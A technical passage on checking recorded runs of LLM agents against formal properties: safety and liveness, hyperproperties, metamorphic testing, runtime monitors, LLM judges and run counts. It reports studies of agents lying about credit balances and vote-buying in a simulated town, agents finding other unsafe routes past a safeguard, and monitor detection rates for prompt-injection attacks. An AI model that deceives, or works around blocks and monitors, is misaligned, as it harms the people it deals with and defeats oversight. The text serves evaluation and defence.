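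Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property *P*, we can add every trace that violates *P* even though each of its finite beginnings could still be continued to satisfy *P*. The enlarged set is a safety property, because any trace outside it has a finite beginning that can't be continued to satisfy *P*. The set of all traces except the added ones is a liveness property, because every finite beginning has a continuation in it. If a beginning can be continued to satisfy *P*, that continuation is in the set. If it can't, none of its continuations were added, so they are all in the set. The traces in both sets are exactly those in *P*.

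The property "no refund for an item until somebody inspects it" has a safety part, which forbids a refund before the inspection, and a liveness part, which requires the inspection to take place. A refund agent that never does anything satisfies only the safety part.

Writers on AI agents often use "safety property" more loosely than its formal definition allows. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any temporal-logic formula that an agent's plan should satisfy, which would include "every order eventually closes". The formal term also has little to do with danger, so a rule that prices must be whole numbers is a safety property.

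### What a finite trace can decide

Alpern and Schneider's definitions apply to infinite traces, and they treat a program that stops as one that repeats its final state forever. A test run is finite, so the tester has to decide whether the system itself ended or only the observation did. If the market closes after 500 steps, an order still open at step 500 has failed to close. If the tester stopped watching at step 500 while the market was still running, the trace is the beginning of a longer one, and the order might have closed at step 501.

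For traces of the second sort, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, replace the usual two truth values with three. A property is true if every possible continuation of the trace would satisfy it, false if no continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. Their example is a C++ program that must not start any thread, or parallel task, until it has finished initialising. The verdict is inconclusive at first. It becomes false if a thread starts too early, and true if initialisation finishes first, whatever happens later.

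For some properties, every finite trace gives an inconclusive verdict. Bauer and colleagues tried their method on 97 formulas from a published collection of specifications for real systems, and 43 were of this kind. The rule that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement has this problem, because any finite trace could continue with an acknowledgement or with a new request that is never answered.

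Engineers often write rules such as "every request is eventually acknowledged", so a verdict that is always "inconclusive" for these rules is not much help. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, therefore divide "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The rule is presumably true if every request has been acknowledged when the trace stops, and presumably false if a request is still waiting. They keep plain "true" and "false" for verdicts that no continuation could overturn. A logic with only two values cannot separate these final verdicts from the provisional ones.

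### A six-event trace, checked by hand

Suppose a tester starts the market with the usual balances and stops it after step 30. Six events take place, and the agents pass at all other steps.

| Step | Event | Buyer | Seller | Refund agent | Total | Open order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The buyer offers 20 credits for item 1 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | item 1 |
| 5 | The seller accepts, and the ledger program moves 20 credits | 580 | 220 | 200 | 1,000 | none |
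| 9 | The buyer reports that item 1 is faulty | 580 | 220 | 200 | 1,000 | none |
| 14 | The refund agent repays 20 credits | 600 | 220 | 180 | 1,000 | none |
| 17 | The buyer offers 15 credits for item 2 | 600 | 220 | 180 | 1,000 | item 2 |
| 24 | The seller asks for 25 credits instead | 600 | 220 | 180 | 1,000 | item 2 |

The total is right in every row, and the refund at step 14 follows an order at step 2. The order for item 1 closed after three steps. The order for item 2 had a deadline of step 37 and had been open for 13 steps when the run stopped.

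| Property | If the trace is complete | Three values | Four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credits always add up to 1,000 | true | inconclusive | presumably true |
| No refund without an earlier order | true | inconclusive | presumably true |
| The order made at step 2 closes within 20 steps | true | true | true |
| Every order closes within 20 steps | false | inconclusive | presumably false |
| Every order eventually closes | false | inconclusive | presumably false |

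The verdict on the total is still "inconclusive" after 30 correct steps because the definition covers every conceivable continuation, including ones in which credits vanish, whether or not the ledger program could produce them. The tester can get a firm answer by limiting the property to the length of the run, as in "the credits add up to 1,000 in every state up to step 30," which is true.

The open order is harder to judge. Treating the trace as complete blames the market for the moment at which the tester stopped it. "Presumably false" is gentler, but it isn't a forecast. It means only that an obligation was outstanding at the end, and the agents still had seven steps in which to agree on a price. (With a deadline of 10 steps, the verdict would have been a definite "false" at step 27.)

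The simplest remedy is to judge only orders whose deadline falls within the run. In a run of 500 steps, these are the orders made by step 480. Similarly, under the market's original success criteria, only complaints made before step 400 count. This leaves orders made in the last 20 steps unchecked, which matters little in a long run. In the 30-step trace, however, the tester could judge only the order for item 1, because it is the only one made by step 10.

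### Properties that no single run can have

Some requirements, which Clarkson and Schneider call hyperproperties, concern several runs together. An ordinary property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so the whole collection of runs that a system can produce either satisfies or violates it.

A limit on an average can apply to each run separately or to all the runs together. Suppose the tester runs the market three times, and the runs contain 20, 20 and 2 orders, which take an average of 4, 5 and 12 steps to close. A rule that the average must be below 6 steps in every run is an ordinary property, and the third run breaks it. But the average over all 42 orders is about 4.9 steps, so the runs meet a rule that the overall average must be below 6. The tester can't check this second rule on the third run alone, because whether that run's delays are acceptable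 depends on the delays in the other runs.

An evaluator can check a population property in a single trace, even though it concerns the whole group of agents. For example, one trace is enough to measure the gap between the richest and poorest agents. Likewise, a rule that two buyers must pay the same price for the same item is an ordinary property if both take part in the same run.

Equal treatment becomes a hyperproperty when it concerns what would have happened to somebody else. Suppose the buyer has a private spending limit that the seller's prices must not reflect. If the seller asks for 28 credits, the tester can't tell from that trace alone whether the limit influenced the price, and has to compare it with runs in which the limit was different.

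Ordinary temporal logic cannot express this comparison, because its formulas refer to one trace at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) extends it with quantifiers such as "for all traces π and π′". A tester can then require that any two runs that look alike to the seller contain the same prices. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) includes robustness and rules about who can learn what among the requirements that need such comparisons.

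Requiring identical prices is too strict for language models. A seller that draws its words at random will name different prices from run to run even if it knows nothing about the limit. Clarkson and Schneider describe a weaker rule for systems with random behaviour, called generalised noninterference. For any two possible runs, there must be a third that has the secret inputs of one and the publicly visible events of the other. In the market, any sequence of prices that can occur with a high limit must also be able to occur with a low one.

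That rule is too weak for this purpose. A seller that asks for 28 credits in 90% of runs with a high limit and in 10% of runs with a low one would satisfy it, since both outcomes are possible with either limit. The rule is also hard to test, because an outcome that hasn't appeared yet might appear in the next run. The tester wants to compare how often each price occurs, which takes many runs.

If a developer makes the market more predictable by only removing possible runs, the new version keeps every ordinary property of the old one but may lose a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't reveal it. A version that always outputs the secret bit does reveal it, even though the old system could have produced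 the same output. Similarly, lowering a seller's temperature to zero could turn a slight tendency to charge richer buyers more into a fixed rule.

### Metamorphic relations

Runs are easier to compare when the tester chooses how they differ. In metamorphic testing, the tester runs a program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo et al., 2018) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the intended program that involves at least two inputs and their outputs.

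Their example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points, *a* and *b*, in a large network whose links work in both directions. Checking the answer directly would mean listing every possible path. But the shortest path from *a* to *b* must be exactly as long as the shortest path from *b* to *a*. If the program returns 14 for one and 15 for the other, it is faulty, even though the tester doesn't know which answer is wrong, or whether both are. Segura, Towey and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic testing*, consider exposing bugs without knowing the correct output one of the method's main strengths. Chen and colleagues report that other researchers used one simple relation to find more than 100 faults in two widely used C compilers.

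Checking a metamorphic relation can reveal a fault but cannot show that a program has none. If the program returned 15 in both directions when the right answer was 14, the relation would still hold.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) expresses these relations in the form *Rᵢ* ⇒ *Rₒ*, meaning that if the inputs stand in one relation, the outputs must stand in another. For agents, the tester also has to decide what counts as the output. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) uses the final state of the environment. If a user asks for a meeting "tomorrow" in one run and gives the date in another, the agent may call different tools and word its reply differently, but the same meeting should end up in the calendar.

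In most cases, though, Gupta's formula checks only that the two final states both achieve the goal or both fail to. An agent that books no meeting in either run therefore satisfies the relation. A tester also needs to check whether the agent achieved the goal.

The same caution applies to consistency in general, because a model can consistently give answers that are not especially good. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 19 scientific problems in eight versions each, such as a paraphrase, a reordering of the facts or a business setting. They scored each answer by how closely its meaning matched a reference solution, and called a model stable on a new version if the score changed by less than 0.05. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was stable 79.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for Hermes-4-70B, but its average score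 was 0.514, compared with 0.667 for Hermes.

De Zarzà and colleagues included the original problem, unchanged, as one of the eight versions to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Any metamorphic test of agents needs a similar baseline, because two runs of the same scenario will differ. In the market, a tester might give the refund agent an extra 100 credits and expect it to pay at least as large a share of valid complaints as before. One pair of runs could easily show the opposite by chance, so the tester should compare a group of runs with the extra credits to a group without them.

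Metamorphic relations can also test how well an agent performs a task when nobody knows the best possible result. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes NoD-DGMT, a method for finding agents that complete a physical task inefficiently. It changes the scenario and reports a violation if the agent then finds a more efficient plan than its original one. For instance, if blocking a corridor leads a robot to a shorter route that was already open, its original route was inefficient.

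### Hard cases

A run can satisfy a property without testing it, which is called vacuous satisfaction. "*p* → *q*" is true whenever *p* is false, so a rule about refunds holds in any run without a valid complaint. In the extreme case, all three agents take no action for 500 steps, and the market satisfies all five rules in the table.

Less extreme cases can be common. If one item in ten arrives faulty and the buyer buys 20 items, about 12% of runs (0.9²⁰) would have no faulty items and so would pass every test of valid refunds without containing any. The tester should check separately that at least one valid complaint occurred. If none did, the result for the refund rule should be inconclusive, because the refund agent neither followed nor broke it.

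If an agent can choose whether the situation a rule covers arises, vacuous satisfaction may hide a fault. Elkoussy and Perez compare two traces in which an agent gives the same correct answer to a question about some code. In the first, the agent searches the code and reads the relevant file, while in the second it answers from memory. The second trace vacuously satisfies the rule that every search must lead to a citation, because the agent never searches. Elkoussy and Perez detect the fault with other rules, which require the agent to search before answering, to open a file, and to mention only things that appeared in the results of its tool calls.

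Testers can also guard against empty passes by measuring what Dantas and colleagues call the "safe success rate", which counts a task only if the agent completes it correctly and keeps the rule throughout. They cite a study of agents that handled transactions, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

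A property can also fail for a moment and then hold again. Suppose the ledger program takes 20 credits from the buyer at step 40 and gives them to the seller at step 41. Between those steps, the total is 980 instead of 1,000. A check of the final balances would miss this, but the run has still violated the invariant, which requires the total to be 1,000 at every step.

Whether this is a real fault depends on what a state is meant to represent. If the program records a state halfway through each transfer, the tester should check the total only between transfers. If another agent could act on the missing credits at step 40, the failure is real. The tester could also require only that the total return to 1,000 within one step. The tester should choose among these properties before seeing the results.

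The same choice arises with run C. Suppose the refund agent notices the double payment and takes the 20 credits back ten steps later. The run still violates "never pay twice" but satisfies "correct every overpayment within 15 steps". The breach of the first rule is irremediable in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because no later step can make the run satisfy that rule, but the damage depends on what the buyer did with the credits. Little harm was done if the buyer still had them, but if it had already spent them, taking them back might have forced it to abandon another purchase.

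Slow drift causes the opposite problem, where every rule holds while the market gets worse. Suppose orders take 4 steps to close at the start of a run, and the delay grows steadily to 19 steps by step 500. No order misses the 20-step deadline, so the run passes. At the same rate, the delay would exceed 20 steps soon after step 533, so a 600-step run would fail.

By the definition, the shorter run preserved the deadline rule. The tester's mistake was to expect a limit on each order to detect a trend across all of them. To detect the trend, the tester could require the average delay in the last 100 steps to be at most one and a half times the average in the first 100. Here the averages are about 17.5 and 5.5, so the run clearly fails. A healthy market would also break this rule occasionally, when a few difficult orders happened to come late in the run, so one failure close to the limit would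 be weak evidence of a problem.

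## How recorded runs are checked against properties

An evaluator judges a run by comparing its trace with a property. The evaluator may be code, a monitor, a model or a person, but it can use only what somebody chose to record. Many wrong verdicts therefore come from a tester's earlier decisions about which events to log and what each of them means.

### From a policy sentence to a decision

τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for simulated companies, has a policy for its online shop. The agent must confirm a customer's ID, by email address or by name and zip code, before it does anything else. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, turn this sentence into a rule that software can check.

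A log records tool calls, so the terms in a property, such as "confirming" and "task", must be matched to specific calls. In one example, confirming becomes a call to the tool that looks up a user by email, and the task becomes a call to the tool that fetches an order's details. The log needs each call's name, arguments and result.

A lookup can fail or find the wrong person. Kamath and colleagues therefore require three true-or-false statements to hold: the lookup found a user, the order exists, and that user owns the order. The call history may not show who owns an order, so their software queries the shop's database. The database may have changed by the time someone checks a trace weeks later, so the log should store the query result at the time of the call.

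**Writing the rule.** In the notation used for the market, the rule is: always (fetch(*order*) → earlier confirmed(owner of *order*)).

**Running the evaluator.** Here is an invented trace.

| Step | Call | Result | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up a user by email | User not found | Nothing |
| 2 | Look up a user by another email | User 812 | Adds 812 to its list of confirmed users |
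| 3 | Fetch order 57 | Order belongs to user 812 | Finds 812 on the list; the rule holds |
| 4 | Fetch order 58 | Order belongs to user 640 | Does not find 640 on the list; the rule fails |

The run fails at step 4. It would have passed, even without step 2, under a looser rule that some lookup must come before any fetch.

The rule is also narrower than the policy because it covers only identification by email. An agent that confirmed a customer's identity by name and zip code would fail until the tester added that alternative. Another shop policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The published formula accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card", so another part of the system has to check that the card exists.

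Language models can translate plain language into formal rules, with mixed results. Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can write rules in their notation from plain language. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Both findings can be right, since the languages and tasks differ. A wrong rule gives verdicts that look as definite as a correct rule's, so a tester should try every new rule on a few short traces whose correct verdicts are obvious.

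### Scoring a trace against many rules

AgentLTL, the software with which Elkoussy and Perez block tool calls that break an ordering rule, can also grade finished traces. It stores each call as a tool name, arguments, a result and a position in the trace. Its rules combine three ingredients:

- ready-made statements about calls, for example that the agent called a tool exactly twice, or with a particular argument;
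- the temporal operators described earlier;
- "for every" and "there exists", applied to data in the trace. A rule can require that every number returned by one tool went into another, although nobody knows the numbers in advance.

The ready-made statement "Before(order, refund)" compares only the first order with the first refund, and it is false if either is missing. In the market, it would fail a run in which no item was faulty, so nothing was refunded. It would also pass a run in which the second refund was for an item nobody had ordered. The tester has to apply the statement separately to each refunded item.

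Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules the trace satisfied:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

Elkoussy and Perez weight the order of the whole sequence at 4, the order of particular pairs of calls at 3, the number of calls at 3, taking the right branch at 2, arguments stated in the prompt at 1.5, and exact arguments, including calculated ones, at 1. With one rule of each kind, the total is 14.5. A trace with two calls swapped would typically break both ordering rules and score 1 − 7/14.5, or 0.52. A trace with one miscalculated argument would score 0.93. These weights suit a benchmark about following procedures, but in the market the miscalculated argument could be the size of a refund. A tester who uses such a score should exclude from the average any rule that must never fail.

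The score distinguishes runs that a test of the final answer cannot tell apart. In Elkoussy and Perez's earlier example, the agent that read the code scores 1 and the agent that answered from memory scores 0, whatever the weights.

The main experiment gave seven open models 12 kinds of procedure, such as repeating a step until a total reaches a target. Each task needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so that a model could not guess what to do from the names. Each model made 360 runs without interference and 360 in which the software blocked calls that broke a rule and warned the model. (The model could insist by repeating the same call.)

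| Model | Correct answers | Compliance | Whole-sequence checks passed | Correct answers with warnings | Compliance with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 62.2% | 84.2% | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 15.3% | 71.1% | 0.823 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 45.0% | 76.7% | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 11.9% | 78.6% | 0.867 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 29.2% | 91.1% | 0.961 |
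| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 68.6% | 40.3% | 0.829 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 0.617 | 11.1% | 30.0% | 0.717 |

Models that answer correctly don't always follow the right procedure, and vice versa. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was nearly always correct but passed few of the checks on the whole sequence, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure fairly well but got most answers wrong. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the ordering failures to shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when they should be made one after another.

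Some of those failures may be harmless. The software derived the rules for each task from a single reference trace, and the strictest rule requires all of that trace's calls in the same order. If two calls don't depend on each other, an agent can swap them without affecting anything, but the run will still fail that rule. A rule copied from one good run can therefore have the same fault as the exact-balance test.

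Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models but lowered the share of correct answers for five. The average share of correct answers still rose by about two percentage points, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B made large gains. Three models complied least under a stricter setting that ended the run after repeated violations.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, with compliance making up half of the reward. Its correct answers on the benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775. On one type of validation task, however, its correct answers fell from six out of seven to one. The untrained model had passed these tasks with very short traces that lacked the required loop, which is close to vacuous satisfaction.

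### What the log leaves out

AgentLTL's benchmark was designed with its rules in mind, so its traces contain everything the rules refer to. Traces collected for another purpose often lack some of that information.

Even a complete list of events can lead to a wrong verdict if the times are wrong. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) record each event's time, actor, type, tool, arguments and labels, and they require all facts produced by one call to share the same time. In the market, an accepted sale lowers the buyer's balance, raises the seller's and closes the order. If the logger gave these three facts successive times, seven sales would take up 21 time points, and another order could seem to miss its 20-step deadline after seven real steps, with no sign of the mistake. They also place the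 logger between the agent and its tools, so the agent does not write its own record.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing information matters. The study took traces from three published collections of agent-security tests, without running any agents, and checked them with MonPoly, an existing temporal monitor whose rules can refer to data and to lengths of time. The study's five general rules each require earlier approval for a risky kind of action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data outside.

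In the AgentDojo collection, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for a recall of 70.1%. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the STAC collection, which contains only attacks, they flagged 347 of 483 (71.8%).

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common attacks are. Kekatos and colleagues do not report it for the alarms; the precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.84 they do report are for sorting 54 tool names into risky kinds. The precision of the alarms can be calculated for a given mix of runs. About 71% of alarms would be correct if half of all runs contained a successful attack, but only about 2% would be if one run in a hundred did. Kekatos and colleagues accordingly recommend using the general rules to choose runs for a person to review, not to block actions automatically.

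Kekatos and colleagues trace the false alarms to the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they examined contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start. The rule "no risky action without an earlier approval" therefore becomes "no risky action", and a simple list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. None of the three collections includes real times, so they could test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" only on logs they wrote themselves.

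The monitor can use relevant history when the traces contain it. AgentDojo's banking runs, for example, show whom the account has dealt with before. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about money with one that flags only transfers to recipients not already in the account's records. False alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, and recall fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. With only 25 runs, the drop in false alarms could be chance, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

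They conclude that the usefulness of such monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. They propose recording 12 fields for every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source of the information, approval, session, the state before, the state after, and how trustworthy the source is. But an approval field is useless if the scenario gives nobody a chance to approve. In τ-bench, where a simulated user talks with the agent throughout the run, 52.5% of 1,980 traces contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything.

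Converting raw events into statements also caused errors. The software first recognised approvals by searching for word fragments, including "ack" for "acknowledge". This fragment matched the tool name "invite_user_to_slack", so inviting a colleague to a chat counted as an approval and silenced every later alarm in the run. Fixing this raised recall on the tests that used Slack from 40.3% to 63.9%. By contrast, four monitoring programs, one of which used a mathematically proven algorithm, agreed on all 347 alarms in STAC. However, they all read the same simplified log, so their agreement is no evidence that the log was correct.

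### Code, monitors and judges

Better logs and formulas are not enough to check a rule about what a message means. On the third collection, R-Judge, the general rules caught only 23.6% of unsafe records, mostly because the harm was in the content, such as bad advice. A common solution is a language-model judge, which reads the trace and answers a question about it.

| Evaluator | What it can decide | How it errs |
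|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Anything it can calculate from recorded values, such as whether the balances add up to 1,000 | Repeats a programming mistake in every run; overlooks cases that the programmer did not foresee |
| Temporal monitor | Rules about order, deadlines and data across the whole trace | Gives a definite but wrong verdict if an event is missing or mislabelled, or if the formula is wrong |
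| Language-model judge | Questions about meaning, such as whether a message misled the buyer | May give different verdicts on the same trace; overlooks details; may favour certain kinds of answer |

Fixed code can do everything a temporal monitor does, but a short formula is easier to inspect and reuse than a program written for one scenario. Errors in either are repeatable. Once Kekatos and colleagues had found the "ack" error, they could correct it and recheck every old trace, whereas a judge's mistake can't be traced to a single line and corrected there.

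Elkoussy and Perez compared a rule with a judge. They asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects, and collected 1,917 traces. The rule required every file and name in the answer to appear in a file that the agent had read. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether the trace supported every claim in the answer. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of traces, but with such low acceptance rates they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.09.

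The judge must have accepted about 3.9% of all traces despite the rule rejecting them, because the two could agree on 77.6% of traces only if they both accepted about 2.5%. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's inference that the judge treated the rule as necessary but not sufficient. The rule also has a known weakness, since it passes "I don't know" because that answer mentions no files. Neither evaluator can serve as the standard for the other, so a person would have to read a sample of the disagreements.

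### How far to trust a judge

Several measurements from 2026 compare judges with people on agents' traces, and most of the results are better. In *SkillForgeBench*, a judge agreed with human decisions 96% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.90. *iPrefBench*, which tests phone agents, reports 95.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.89. Both judges checked one criterion at a time. *ParaAgent* used broader labels, and agreement was 89% on an answer's quality, 83% on its faithfulness and 81% on its usefulness. Narrow questions probably raise agreement, though the tasks and models also differ.

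Small choices in how agreement is measured can make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge that used grading notes and a majority vote over several attempts, but the paper counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Results also depend on which judge is used. *iOSWorld* (2026) had five alternative judges rescore 128 runs of a phone agent, and one erred in the opposite direction from the others. On 32 runs by a different agent, a judge from another company reached a kappa of only 0.66 with human graders.

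Long runs are harder to judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that a computer-using agent may take hundreds of steps, and that each must be judged in light of the steps before it. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists errors that judges make specifically with traces: preferring the longer of two traces whether or not the extra steps helped, and overlooking calls to nonexistent tools or wrong arguments. To catch these errors, it deliberately damages a correct trace and checks whether the judge notices. A tester could do this in the market by adding a second payment to run A's trace. This method needs no human labels, but it tests the judge only on the kinds of damage the tester thought of.

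A judge with high agreement can still give a badly wrong pass rate when failures are rare. Suppose a tester runs the market 1,000 times and uses a judge to check whether the refund agent misled the buyer, which happened in 10 runs. The judge catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 runs, or about 50. About 50 of the 58 flagged runs are therefore false positives, and the reported pass rate is 94.2% instead of 99%. The judge was still right about nearly 95% of the runs, much like the better judges above.

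The judge's errors also distort comparisons between versions. If a new refund agent misleads the buyer in 40 runs, the same judge correctly flags 32 of them and wrongly flags 48 others, for a total of 80. The number of flagged runs rises by only 38%, even though actual failures have quadrupled.

A tester who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it. If *m* is the share of runs flagged, *d* the share of real failures that the judge catches and *a* the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, then

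true failure rate = (*m* − *a*) ÷ (*d* − *a*)

In the first version, this gives (0.0575 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on *a*. If the tester had estimated *a* as 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give a failure rate of 2.3%, and an estimate of 6% would give a negative rate. Comparisons with people on about 100 traces cannot estimate *a* that precisely.

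Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge removes only the errors that vary between attempts, so a judge that always mistakes a polite refusal for a deception will still do so. In *SkillForgeBench*, two runs of the same judge disagreed with each other on 3.29% of decisions, almost as often as they disagreed with people.

### Flagging with a model, confirming with records

False alarms do less harm if something more reliable checks each one. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with a simulated town in which ten agents live together for 15 days, run with five different populations. The software logs every action, so code can count thefts and assaults, which agents commit using dedicated tools. There is no such tool for deception, which happens in ordinary speech.

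Akkil and colleagues gave all 70,489 logged actions to Gemini 2.5 Flash in batches of 50, and it flagged 81 as deceptive. They then compared each flag with the credit ledger, the votes and proposals, and the action log.

| Result of the check | Flags |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as deception | 39 |
| Part of an openly declared experiment with false claims | 11 |
| Not deception | 14 |
| Impossible to check | 17 |

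In one confirmed case, an agent begged for a credit because it was "dying", but records showed it had about 15. In another, a transfer failed, and two seconds later the agent said it had sent the credit. One of the rejected flags was for a complaint that another agent had stolen credits and set a building on fire. The complaint was true, but the model had labeled it a fabrication.

Fewer than half of the model's flags were confirmed, so the raw count would have been a poor measure. The confirmed count is also imperfect, because Akkil and colleagues checked what the model had flagged, which removes false alarms but cannot recover lies the model missed. They describe their figures as lower bounds and give several reasons. The model was given only the first 300 characters of an action's details, and only alongside the other actions in its batch, so it could easily miss an omission or a misleading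 half-truth. Nine batches failed for technical reasons, and the software recorded all their actions, up to 450, as innocent. The model also judged agents from its own family, which may have made it more lenient. It flagged every use of the tools for theft, assault and arson, but the tools' names identify the offence.

Some lies are also easier to check against the records than others. A false statement about a balance is easy to confirm from the ledger, but a false promise or an invented motive leaves no trace there. The 17 flags that nobody could check are inconclusive. Treating them as innocent would make agents that lie about unrecorded things look honest. If all 17 were real and the declared experiments were also counted, the total would be 67 instead of 39.

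The rule for confirming a case can change the property being checked. Akkil and colleagues define vote-buying as offering credits or favours for a vote, but they generally confirm a case only if both the payment and the promised vote took place. One population made about 25 offers, but only two deals across all five populations were confirmed. They sensibly report offers and completed deals separately, because a tester who wants to forbid offers needs the number of offers.

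Counting flags can overstate the number of separate episodes. An agent that tells the same lie to five others produces five flags, and the 29 flags in one population came from about six episodes.

To show how much the procedure misses, a person could read a random sample of the actions that the model did not flag. Code could also compare every message that mentions a balance with the ledger, whether or not a model flagged it.

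## How many runs a verdict needs

Even a perfect evaluator decides only whether a property held in one run, but a useful claim about the system has to cover future runs. The claim is that the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a new run of the scenario satisfies the property, is at least θ. The tester chooses this threshold before the runs begin. Dantas and colleagues recommend stating safety rules for agents in this form, for example that the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is below 0.01.

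The satisfaction probability depends on the scenario as well as the agents. Suppose the refund agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying a refund twice at each step. It gets through 500 steps without a double payment 95% of the time, but through 5,000 steps only 61% of the time. A satisfaction probability therefore means little unless the tester also states the horizon (the length of the run).

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

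Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, describes testing software that runs a scenario *n* times, counts the runs that pass and gives one of three verdicts. The verdict depends on a Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the satisfaction probability. If the true probability is *p*, the observed share of passing runs will lie within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* in 95% of such tests. The 95% Wilson interval contains every value of *p* that is this close to the observed share. With *p̂* for the observed share and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

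[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above θ, "fail" if the whole interval is below θ, and "inconclusive" if θ lies inside it. Bhardwaj's example uses θ = 0.85 and an agent that passes 90% of its runs.

| Runs | Runs that pass | Wilson interval | Verdict | Fewest passes for "pass" | Most passes for "fail" |
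|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | inconclusive | 48 | 37 |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | inconclusive | 92 | 78 |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass | 180 | 160 |

One more failure would make the pass at 200 runs inconclusive. The result would also be inconclusive under the Clopper–Pearson interval, a more cautious method that Bhardwaj uses in the formal proofs, because the interval's lower end is 84.98%.

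A good system can easily fail to get a "pass" by chance. If the true satisfaction probability is exactly 90%, the chance of a "pass" is 11% with 50 runs, 32% with 100 and 56% with 200. Nearly all the other verdicts are "inconclusive". The tester then has to make more runs, accept a lower threshold or report the result as inconclusive. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs.

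A simpler practice is to compare the observed success rate directly with a threshold, which always gives a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes tests of 10 to 50 runs in which a task that should succeed 90% of the time has to reach 80%. An agent that really succeeds only 70% of the time would pass such a test 38% of the time with 10 runs and 8% of the time with 50.

Runs that never test the property don't count towards *n*. In the market, about 12% of runs with 20 purchases contain no faulty item, so 50 runs provide only about 44 tests of the refund rule. Extra runs cannot correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

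Comparing two versions takes more runs than comparing one version with a fixed threshold, because both results vary by chance. By Bhardwaj's formula, a tester needs 215 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%. AgentAssay reports a regression only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least δ, the smallest drop that matters.

With this second condition, the rule detects only about half of the regressions whose true drop is exactly δ, instead of the stated 90%. The observed drop in these cases falls short of δ about half the time, however many runs the tester makes. To detect drops of ten percentage points reliably, a tester needs to set δ well below ten.

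### Wald's sequential test

Fixing the number of runs in advance is wasteful when the answer becomes obvious early. Abraham Wald developed a test for quality control in which the tester decides after each observation whether to continue.

1. The tester chooses an acceptable satisfaction probability, say 0.90, and an unacceptable one, 0.80. The tester also chooses a 5% chance of failing an acceptable system (α) and a 10% chance of passing an unacceptable one (β).
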